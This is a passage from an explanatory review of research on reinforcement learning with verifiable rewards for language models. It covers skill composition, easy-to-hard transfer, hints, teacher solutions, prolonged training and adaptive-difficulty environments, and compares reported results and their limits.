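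Another of their experiments tests easy-to-hard transfer without combining skills. They trained a model to find an unknown number by working backwards through 2 to 5 operations. It then solved nearly all problems of that length and 38.9% of those with 6 to 9 operations. Further training on the short problems, this time with GRPO, lowered its accuracy on the long ones to 25.6%. Using GRPO on the long problems instead raised it to 96.0%. The model already solved the short problems almost every time, so most groups of attempts would have had zero advantage. Zhang, Neubig and Yue had also found little benefit from training on problems within the range that pretraining already covered.

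Training on easy problems did help when the model still had something to learn from them. A third group of models had been trained on examples that applied two methods, working forwards and working backwards, at random to every kind of problem. GRPO on short problems trained these models to choose the method that suited each problem, and their accuracy on long problems rose from 47.0% to 60.0%. GRPO on the long problems raised it to 95.7%. Choosing between known methods is elicitation, and here it carried over from easy problems to hard ones.

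### Practising skills separately or together

Two later studies directly compare practice on single skills with practice on combined problems. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused 24 of the string functions and added rules about which earlier results each step receives. For example, a third step might take only the first step's output, or the first two steps' outputs joined together. They fine-tuned a model on worked three-function problems, then gave copies of it 300 reinforcement learning updates on either single skills or three-function problems. On new four-function problems, the fine-tuned model scored 4.8%, compared with 14.8% after further training on single skills and 42.6% after further training on three-function problems.

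All these models had already seen worked combinations during fine-tuning, yet practice on single skills was still far less useful than practice on combinations. Transfer from combinations to single skills was strong. For a model that had seen only three-function problems, reinforcement learning raised the score on single functions by 43.7 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning.

Kong and colleagues also removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning problems, then put them back either as single-function problems or inside combinations. The single-function problems improved accuracy only slightly on deeper combinations that used those functions, while the combinations restored much of the lost accuracy. Transfer to new combinations was best when supervised fine-tuning covered every basic skill and reinforcement learning used combinations that fine-tuning had not included.

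*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry on data structures such as lists. A single-skill problem might ask for the result of inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], which is [1, 2, 4, 3] when positions are counted from zero. A compound problem might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on sizes 5 to 10 and tested it on sizes up to 30.

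They tested three kinds of compound problem:

- When the model repeated one operation, practice on single operations helped a little with compound problems.
- When insertions alternated with deletions, it helped hardly at all. The same was true of two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.
- When the solution split into branches whose results the model later had to merge, accuracy on compound problems soon fell to near zero after single-step practice. Practice on compound problems did much better, but accuracy still dropped steeply as problems grew.

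In every case, compound practice kept or improved the model's accuracy on single operations.

The group's theory explains why the transfer is lopsided. Suppose a model has an error rate of ε on the single operations it practised. Its failure rate on a chain of T operations is at most C × ε, where C is at least T and grows as practice covers the situations in the chain less well. With a 1% error rate and 20 operations, the limit is 20% at best. It rises to 60% if some situations are three times as common in the chains as in practice. In branching problems, the model can also face a choice between several next steps. Single-operation practice never presents that choice, so the theory gives no guarantee for these problems.

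Errors don't build up in the other direction, from compound problems to single operations. If a mistake on the first operation ruins the whole problem, a model that solves 90% of compound problems must get at least 90% of first operations right.

The comparison favours compound practice in two other ways. He and colleagues trained both versions for the same number of steps, but one compound problem can contain ten operations, so the model trained on compound problems got far more practice at the basic skill. In the branching test, the models started close to 100% on single steps. Practice on those steps would have produced few groups of attempts with both successes and failures, so it transferred poorly partly because the model could learn little from it.

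### Joining ordinary mathematics problems

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to problems from the MATH training set. It joins two problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. In one example, the answer to the first problem, X, is the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, so X is 7. The second problem is to simplify an algebraic expression. Xu and colleagues replace a 1 in that expression with Y and state that Y is 6 less than X. The model then has to solve the first problem before it can finish the second, though the reward checks only the final answer.

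Combining problems was meant to make use of those that had become too easy. In an ordinary run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of training problems that the model solved in all eight attempts passed 50% within 50 updates and settled around 75%. The table compares training on the original problems with training on two-part ones. The three-part problems measure transfer to greater depth, and AIME 2024 measures transfer to ordinary contest problems. For the AIME results, both training sets have about 12,000 problems.

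| Qwen3 model | Three-part problems, original training | Three-part problems, two-part training | AIME 2024, original training | AIME 2024, two-part training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% | 26.1% | 29.2% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% | 34.4% | 43.3% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% | 25.2% | 47.7% |

The gains on three-part problems are large at every model size, but they are averages over single attempts, so greater reliability on each part could explain them. If errors are independent, the 4B model's rise from 40.3% to 69.4% on three-part problems corresponds to a rise from 74% to 89% on each part. Unlike the experiment with string functions, this one does not show that the model lacked the ability to combine skills.

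The controls show that the link between the two problems matters. The 4B model averaged 28.1% over six tests after training on the original problems and 30.3% after training on joined ones. Training on two problems placed side by side without a link gave an average of 24.8%, and training on joined problems that supplied the first answer gave 28.0%. The model therefore benefited only when it had to work out the first answer and use it.

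The clearest evidence on easy problems comes from 7,200 that the 4B model was already solving every time partway through training. Further training on these problems individually raised its average only from 22.2% to 22.6%, even with up to 32 attempts per problem to find a mistake. Joining them in pairs, so that the model had to chain them, raised the average to 24.9% with only eight attempts each.

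Training worked best when the number of parts per problem increased in stages. Continuing the ordinary run with two-part problems raised the 4B model's AIME 2024 score from 23.3% to 33.0%, and moving on to three-part problems raised it to 37.9%. Some of this gain may come from the additional training. Starting directly on three-part problems was no better than starting on two-part ones.

### The shape of a solution

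Lengthening a chain of skills is only one way to make a combination harder. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) criticise earlier work, including that of Yuan and colleagues, for treating combination as simple chaining. They separate transfer to longer problems from transfer to new arrangements of the same length. They use Countdown because each solution has a clear structure. For example, (7 − 1) × (9 − 5) = 24 splits into two expressions of two numbers each, whereas 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 has one number on the left and a three-number expression on the right.

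Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters improved on longer puzzles after training on ones with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, they solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles.

To test whether the model could learn arrangements it hadn't trained on, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C, along with all its four-number extensions. The 1.5B model learned to use these forms anyway, starting with the three-number form. The base model could already write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, so training taught it when to use them rather than how to write them. Park and colleagues take no position on whether that counts as discovery or as sharpening what the model already had.

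The models learned balanced solutions first and right-heavy ones last. When the final operation was division, the 1.5B model's balanced four-number answers were correct 88% of the time, compared with 77% for left-heavy and 61% for right-heavy ones. Balanced solutions have fewer layers of nesting, which may be enough to explain their lead. Left-heavy and right-heavy solutions have the same number of layers, so nesting depth can't explain the gap between them. Park and colleagues attribute that gap to what they call a lookahead bottleneck. To write 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), the model has to commit to "8 ÷" before it has written the expression that makes this a good choice.

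In the 7B model, the gap for division narrowed to 83% versus 80%, and right-heavy answers were slightly more reliable for subtraction. The bottleneck may therefore matter less in larger models. Weak evidence suggests that the bottleneck extends beyond puzzles. In proofs by a 32B theorem-proving model, right-heavy structures made up 29% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35% in its earlier fine-tuning data. Park and colleagues could not test the model between the two stages.

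These results make depth a less reliable measure of difficulty, because two problems can have the same number of operations and the same nesting depth but differ in how easily a model learns them. Training on problems that combine only a few skills may therefore transfer well to deeper problems with structures seen in training, and less well to others.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies generally find that reinforcement learning on problems that combine two or three skills improves results on deeper combinations, while practicing the same skills one at a time helps much less. The main exception is DELTA's programming tests, where practice on separate skills carried over to combinations. The studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills, and on how far that ability generalizes.

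The model's initial success rate probably explains much of the conflict over starting it. Kong and colleagues give a formula for how strongly correct attempts favour a useful move, such as passing the first result to the second step. If the model makes the move in a fraction p of its attempts, and making it raises the chance of success by Δ, then

share of correct attempts with the move − p = p(1 − p)Δ / (overall success rate)

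Suppose the model makes the move in 10% of attempts, succeeds in half of those, and fails in all the others. The overall success rate is 5%, and the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 0.9. Training strongly reinforces the move because it appears in all the correct attempts but only a tenth of attempts overall. If the model never makes the move, p is zero and training can't reinforce it.

Yuan and colleagues trained their model on the smallest possible combinations, with 16 attempts at each. If 5% of attempts succeeded, 56% of these groups of 16 would contain at least one correct answer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to chains of three to five parts, with eight attempts at each. If the model almost never solved those chains, GRPO had no signal to learn from, and the failure would show only that the jump in difficulty was too large. Reinforcement learning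 on two-part problems, starting from the same model, would test this. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which reuses the string functions, avoids the difficulty by first training its model on 200,000 two-function chains.

What the model learned in pretraining also matters. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) studied merged rewriting steps like those that Abdulsalam and colleagues found. The merged steps appeared only if pretraining had organised the basic steps into procedures, as well as showing the model those steps. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successes produced many shortcuts, a large share of them invalid, whereas reinforcement learning concentrated on valid ones. This may also be why supervised fine-tuning on pairs did so poorly with the string functions.

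Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new skill. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say a model that progresses from solving two-part chains to solving five-part chains is improving an existing strategy. Yuan and colleagues would call solving the longer chains a new skill if the model could not solve them before. Both descriptions fit a model that uses a method it already had for combining skills to solve problems it previously could not.

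How widely a model can apply the skill of combining depends on how much the combinations have in common. In every chain of string functions, the output of one function becomes the input of the next, so a model that learns this once can use it for any pair. The joined mathematics problems share a similar rule. In *OMEGA*, however, each pair of skills needs its own connecting idea, so learning to combine one pair may help little with another. Training on some of the *OMEGA* combinations and testing on the rest would show whether Yuan and colleagues are right that the model only lacked a reason to combine its skills.

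The data-structure experiments suggest that a model trained on compound problems would still struggle when a task also needs an unfamiliar skill. After this training, the models improved only modestly on tasks such as organising points in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a data structure.

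## Problems the model never solves: hints, teachers and longer training

Practice on easier problems helps with a hard one only if it eventually leads the model to produce some correct rollouts on the hard problem. Until then, the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. DELTA avoided this by giving partial credit for nearly correct programs, but a contest mathematics problem usually has a single answer, which leaves no basis for partial credit. Researchers have tried giving the model part of a solution, training it on a few solutions from a teacher, and training for much longer on a wider range of difficulty.

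Cai and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate on that problem is below about 1.2%.

### When easy problems get in the way

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether training on easy problems helps a model learn to solve problems it has never solved. They collected 256 mathematics problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They trained the model on these problems alone or mixed them with easy ones, which it solved about 30% of the time. They also tried adding hints to the hard problems. The table gives scores in percent, all measured without hints. HMMT is usually a harder contest than AIME.

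| Training problems | Hard training problems, pass@1 | Hard training problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with hints | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

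Adding easy problems made the model better at both contests, whose problems it could already solve fairly often, but worse at the hard training problems, which it almost never solved.

Qu and colleagues attribute the harm to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns rewards. The model uses the same parameters for all the problems, so rapid progress on easy ones can stall progress on hard ones. In a small demonstration that paired one hard problem with one easy problem, learning on the hard problem slowed greatly when the easy one was unrelated, and a related easy problem did less harm.

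Dilution may explain part of the effect, since only half the rollouts go to hard problems in an equal mix, and only a fifth do with 1,000 easy problems. But progress on the hard problems levelled off in the equal mix and continued in the hard-only run, so adding easy problems probably did more than slow learning.

The hard-only run also shows that a model can learn "unsolved" problems without any help. The base model's average success rate on them was 0.57%, or about one in 175 attempts. A problem with that success rate would go unsolved in a 128-attempt screen 48% of the time. In training, about 4% of groups of eight rollouts on such a problem would contain a success, enough to start learning on some of the 256 problems. Most of the rise in pass@16, from 7.4% to 32.9%, came from this ordinary training.

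### Starting partway through a solution

In POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), the model continues from the opening of a human-written solution. For each problem, the researchers try openings of several lengths and keep the shortest one that lets the base model solve the problem at least once. If none works, they pick a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Training then uses equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions of the hard problems. GRPO reinforces only the text the model generates, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the hint.

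Practice with hints can also help the model solve the unhinted version. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success. If a hint supplies the first six steps, the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, and 40% of groups contain a success. Suppose the model then practices with the hint until it gets each of the last four steps right 90% of the time. Without the hint, it now solves the problem about once in 98 attempts, and about 8% of groups contain a success, so GRPO can start to reinforce the early steps as well.

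This account requires the model to reach the hinted position at least occasionally without the hint. Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models do so partly because they go back over earlier steps. While working from a hint, the model often rederives or questions what the hint says, so it also practises in positions closer to the start. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the hint. The model then did better on hinted problems and worse on unhinted ones, as their explanation predicts.

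Hints raised pass@16 on the hard problems from 32.9% to 42.5%, or about 25 more of the 256 problems. They also largely removed the harm from mixing in easy problems. But the model had trained on these hard problems, so it may have learned some of their answers or methods without getting better at hard problems in general. The AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 contests are a better test of general improvement. Hints added 3.5 points to pass@1 on AIME and 6.8 on HMMT, but only 1.2 and 3.7 points to pass@16.

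The human solutions contain ideas that the model may lack, so POPE could add knowledge as well as elicit what the model already knows. But the model benefited more from continuing from a human idea than from copying the whole solution. Supervised fine-tuning on the full human solutions raised pass@16 on the hard problems only to 12.4% and lowered AIME 2025 accuracy from 48.1% to 33.9%.

### Hints from the model's own rare successes

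Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, used hints that contain no outside knowledge. Their method, PrefixRL, starts with 1,000 problems that a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on written reasoning failed in all 512 attempts. The researchers kept sampling from the same model until it solved each problem once. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length to make 3,000 hinted problems, then trained on these and the 1,000 originals.

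With the same total compute, including that used to find the solutions, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original problems ended more than 45 percentage points above that of the best alternative, supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the alternative's accuracy with about half the compute. On AIME 2025, pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. The advantage over the other methods grew with more attempts, reaching 28 percentage points at 64 attempts, so the model had not only become more consistent on problems it could already solve in a few tries.

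The base model generated everything in these hints. The gains on the training problems count as generalization if the base model is allowed 512 attempts, but as elicitation under the larger budget used to find the hints, because the base model solved every problem within that budget. PrefixRL in effect searches for rare successes once and reuses them throughout training, whereas ordinary RLVR has to find them again by chance.

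The model learned more than how to copy the solutions it was shown. In another experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained only on hinted problems, and accuracy still rose on the unhinted versions, which they call back-generalization. This transfer was slower when the hints covered nearly the whole solution. On one problem, more than half of the hints mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model at first used it in about 90% of its hinted answers. During training, the model gradually switched to an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which it had initially used less than 2% of the time, and its unhinted answers changed in the same way. The better approach was rare but already present, so this example fits the view that training elicits abilities the model already has.

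Related problems can also serve as hints. One problem asks for the smallest number of games that every team in a 30-team league could play, given the games already played within its two divisions. Another asks when 300 people might be unable to form new friendships so that everyone has the same number of friends. Both reduce to drawing links between points so that every point has the same number of links. Training on the league problem alone raised pass@4 on it to 18%. Training with the friendship problem and its solution added to the prompt raised pass@4 to 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem. An unrelated geometry problem brought no such benefit. The friendship solution was in the prompt throughout, so the model may have partly memorized it, though its own solutions were worded differently.

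Hints from Qwen3-4B helped the Llama model about as much as its own hints did. This suggests that outside ideas added little and that the main benefit came from starting at a point where success was likely. Llama's hints helped Qwen less.

### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues use a teacher model to get past the same obstacle. Their method has three stages, which they repeat for three rounds:

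- They sort the training problems by the number of attempts before the first success, up to 256.
- A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems, some that the student rarely solves and some just beyond its reach. The student trains on these solutions by supervised fine-tuning.
- The student then trains with GRPO on a range of difficulties chosen from the first stage. If most problems are still out of reach, the range includes easier ones, so that enough groups contain a success.

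The researchers applied this to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved. After the three rounds, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 that they had solved before. In most other experiments that tracked individual problems, models lost more problems than they gained.

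The paper doesn't show how much of this came from the teacher, because it compares only the base model, ordinary RLVR and the complete method. The complete method also selects problems by difficulty and repeats the selection as the model changes, and either could help without a teacher. A run with the same three rounds but no teacher solutions would separate these effects. Replacing the teacher's solutions with the student's own rare successes, as in PrefixRL, would also do this, and would show whether the student needed new ideas or only more examples of success.

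Judging by their low starting scores, the base models probably failed many problems because of how they finished or formatted their answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 9.2% of MATH500 with one attempt, whereas Shao and colleagues measured 36.8% for the same model. With 256 attempts, it solved 73.6%. Nguyen and colleagues found that the smaller Llama-3.2-3B solved 91.3% with 128 attempts and no further training. Even after Cai and colleagues' full method, the 8B model reached only 88.0%. The teacher's solutions all had a clear structure and a boxed final answer, so a few dozen of them could have corrected the finishing and formatting problems without teaching any mathematics.

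This matters for the headline result because Llama accounts for 90 of the 226 newly solved problems. Qwen3-8B is also an exception to the general pattern, since its pass@256 on AIME 2025 and MATH500 was higher after ordinary RLVR than after the teacher method. The paper's single-attempt scores are even less reliable. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 after the full method is 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another.

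In two of the three models with published round-by-round counts, nearly all the progress on the training problems came in the first round. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of problems still unsolved in 256 attempts fell from 113 to 41, then rose slightly to 43 and 45. For Qwen3-8B, it fell in every round, from 88 to 71, 58 and 48.

There is better evidence that a large set of worked solutions can widen coverage. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 103,000 problems with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with DAPO. Coverage over 256 attempts held steady or rose on all six tests after supervised fine-tuning, but after DAPO it rose on the two AIME tests and fell on the other four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.1% to 66.9%). This agrees with Yue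 and colleagues' results on distillation, but it does not show that 20 to 43 solutions are enough.

### Training for thousands of steps

Another possibility is that RLVR runs usually stop too early. In ProRL, a May 2025 project, Nvidia researchers continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model far longer than usual, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. The model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. A penalty kept it close to a reference copy of itself, and the researchers periodically replaced that copy with a newer version so that the model could keep changing. They concluded that prolonged training can greatly expand what a model can solve, especially where the base model is weak.

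Wu and colleagues, a group of eight that includes four members of the ProRL project, tested that conclusion with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model did not, and failed 175 that the base model solved. In mathematics, it gained 9 and lost 62. Chance would produce some changes in both directions, but not such a large imbalance.

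The results varied by task, as these examples from the first version show:

- On one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a box-moving task and colouring graphs with 20 points, the trained model stayed ahead at the largest budget tested. These are the best cases for expanded coverage.
- On another set of hard graph-colouring problems, the trained model solved 96% at the first attempt and the base model 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved 100%, so training had made the model far more reliable without widening its coverage.
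- On counting animals' legs, the trained model led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024.

The AIME 2024 comparison is harder to interpret. The base model solved 93.3% of the problems in 8,192 attempts and the trained model solved 83.3%, but with that many attempts, a model with more varied answers can reach the right one by guessing, even if its reasoning is no better. The leg-counting result may have the same weakness.

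Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that ProRL's mathematics scores also levelled off at about 3,000 steps, then declined with further training. When they continued from that point with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16, the scores rose again. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1.6% in a group of 16 and 40% in a group of 512. They also argue that training with small groups can lower the probability of correct answers missing from the sample, and that large groups reduce this side effect. On this view, some apparent limits of RLVR result from too little sampling, although a higher average score does not show that coverage grew.

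Longer training with ordinary methods can make things worse, as it did in the overtraining study by Chen and colleagues. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compares two checkpoints from one training run on 150 problems, with 320 attempts at each problem. The model solved 91 problems at step 50. By step 275 it no longer solved 33 of those, and it solved no new ones. Bad luck in sampling doesn't explain the losses, because the later model solved none of the 33 even with 2,048 attempts, but solved all of 33 comparable problems within 64.

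Neither result rules out a gain from ProRL's precautions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that cancelled a planned longer run after a test on 30 problems, in which the base model had solved 20 in 64 attempts and the trained model had solved 19. The paper calls this result decisive for the team's setup, but leaves open whether a recipe like ProRL's would have done better.

### Problems that get harder as the model improves

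A fixed set of problems eventually becomes too easy, while its hardest problems may stay out of reach. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) introduced 400 programs, called environments, that generate problems at any difficulty and check the answers. In one, the model sorts a list, which gets longer as the difficulty level rises. Others involve integrals, Sudoku or tasks from programming contests, which the model must solve without running code. The researchers designed the levels so that solving a harder problem includes solving an easier one of the same kind.

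Every environment starts at level 0. Once the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the current top level, the program adds the next level. It also drops the lowest levels when the range becomes too wide. Each environment keeps its own range, so the model can be sorting long lists while still working on the simplest Sudoku puzzles.

About 1,100 GPU hours of this training raised the second ProRL model's average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours raised it by 0.49 points. However, the two runs used different problems as well as different ways of setting difficulty, and the original training had already stalled. A tougher comparison would have used the 512-rollout method that got the same model improving again.

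To isolate the effect of adjusting difficulty, Zeng and colleagues also trained four models on 256 environments, either with adjustable levels or with levels drawn evenly from 0 to 20. The adjustable version did better for all four models on 50 kinds of problem left out of training. After 400 steps, the top levels it had reached ranged from 0 to 12, which means much of the fixed range was still too hard. In separate runs on sorting and multiplication, a fixed range of levels 0 and 1 became too easy, and the model stopped learning once it had mastered both levels.

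Mordig and colleagues found no benefit from ordering problems by difficulty, but all their training problems were fairly short. The fixed difficulty range of 0 to 20 wasted many attempts on problems far beyond the model. An experiment with shuffled problems, in which each environment's fixed range ends at the level its adjustable version reached, would show whether the gradual increase matters or only the choice of levels.

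Adding variety by moving from 1 environment to 4, 16 and 256 also improved results on the 50 unseen kinds of problem at every step, even though one environment can generate unlimited problems. This is evidence of transfer between kinds of task, but it is unclear whether it is generalization or elicitation, because the reported results are average accuracy and not coverage over many attempts. RLVE supplies no solutions, so any new ability has to come from the model's own attempts, with each difficulty level making the next one reachable.

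### Larger models and open problems

The hint, teacher and RLVE experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest models in the other studies of easy-to-hard transfer have only a few tens of billions. Wu and colleagues' comparison includes models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how many questions each trained model gained and lost relative to its starting model, out of about 3,000 to 3,400.

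| Trained model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2, 1.5B | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 16 | 23 |

The larger models lost fewer questions but also gained fewer. The table does not establish a trend with size, because the training recipes differ and the stronger starting models had fewer unsolved questions left to gain.

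The leading AI systems of late 2026 have solved previously open mathematical problems, which is strong evidence of ability. In experiments on contest problems, a model may have memorized a published solution or guessed the answer. Neither can explain a computer-checked proof of an open problem. Solving open problems also shows that training on problems with known answers does not limit a system to results people already have.

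An open problem may not be much harder than the training problems. A developer might train on research-level problems, use hints or teacher solutions, or reward proofs that a program can check without knowing an answer in advance. If the developer doesn't disclose the training problems, outsiders can't tell how much harder the open problem was. A solution also doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because the system may combine a stronger base model with a very large number of attempts, tools and many agents working together. To test easy-to-hard transfer, outsiders would need the base model's success rates on the training problems and a run of the base model on the open problem with the same tools and budget.
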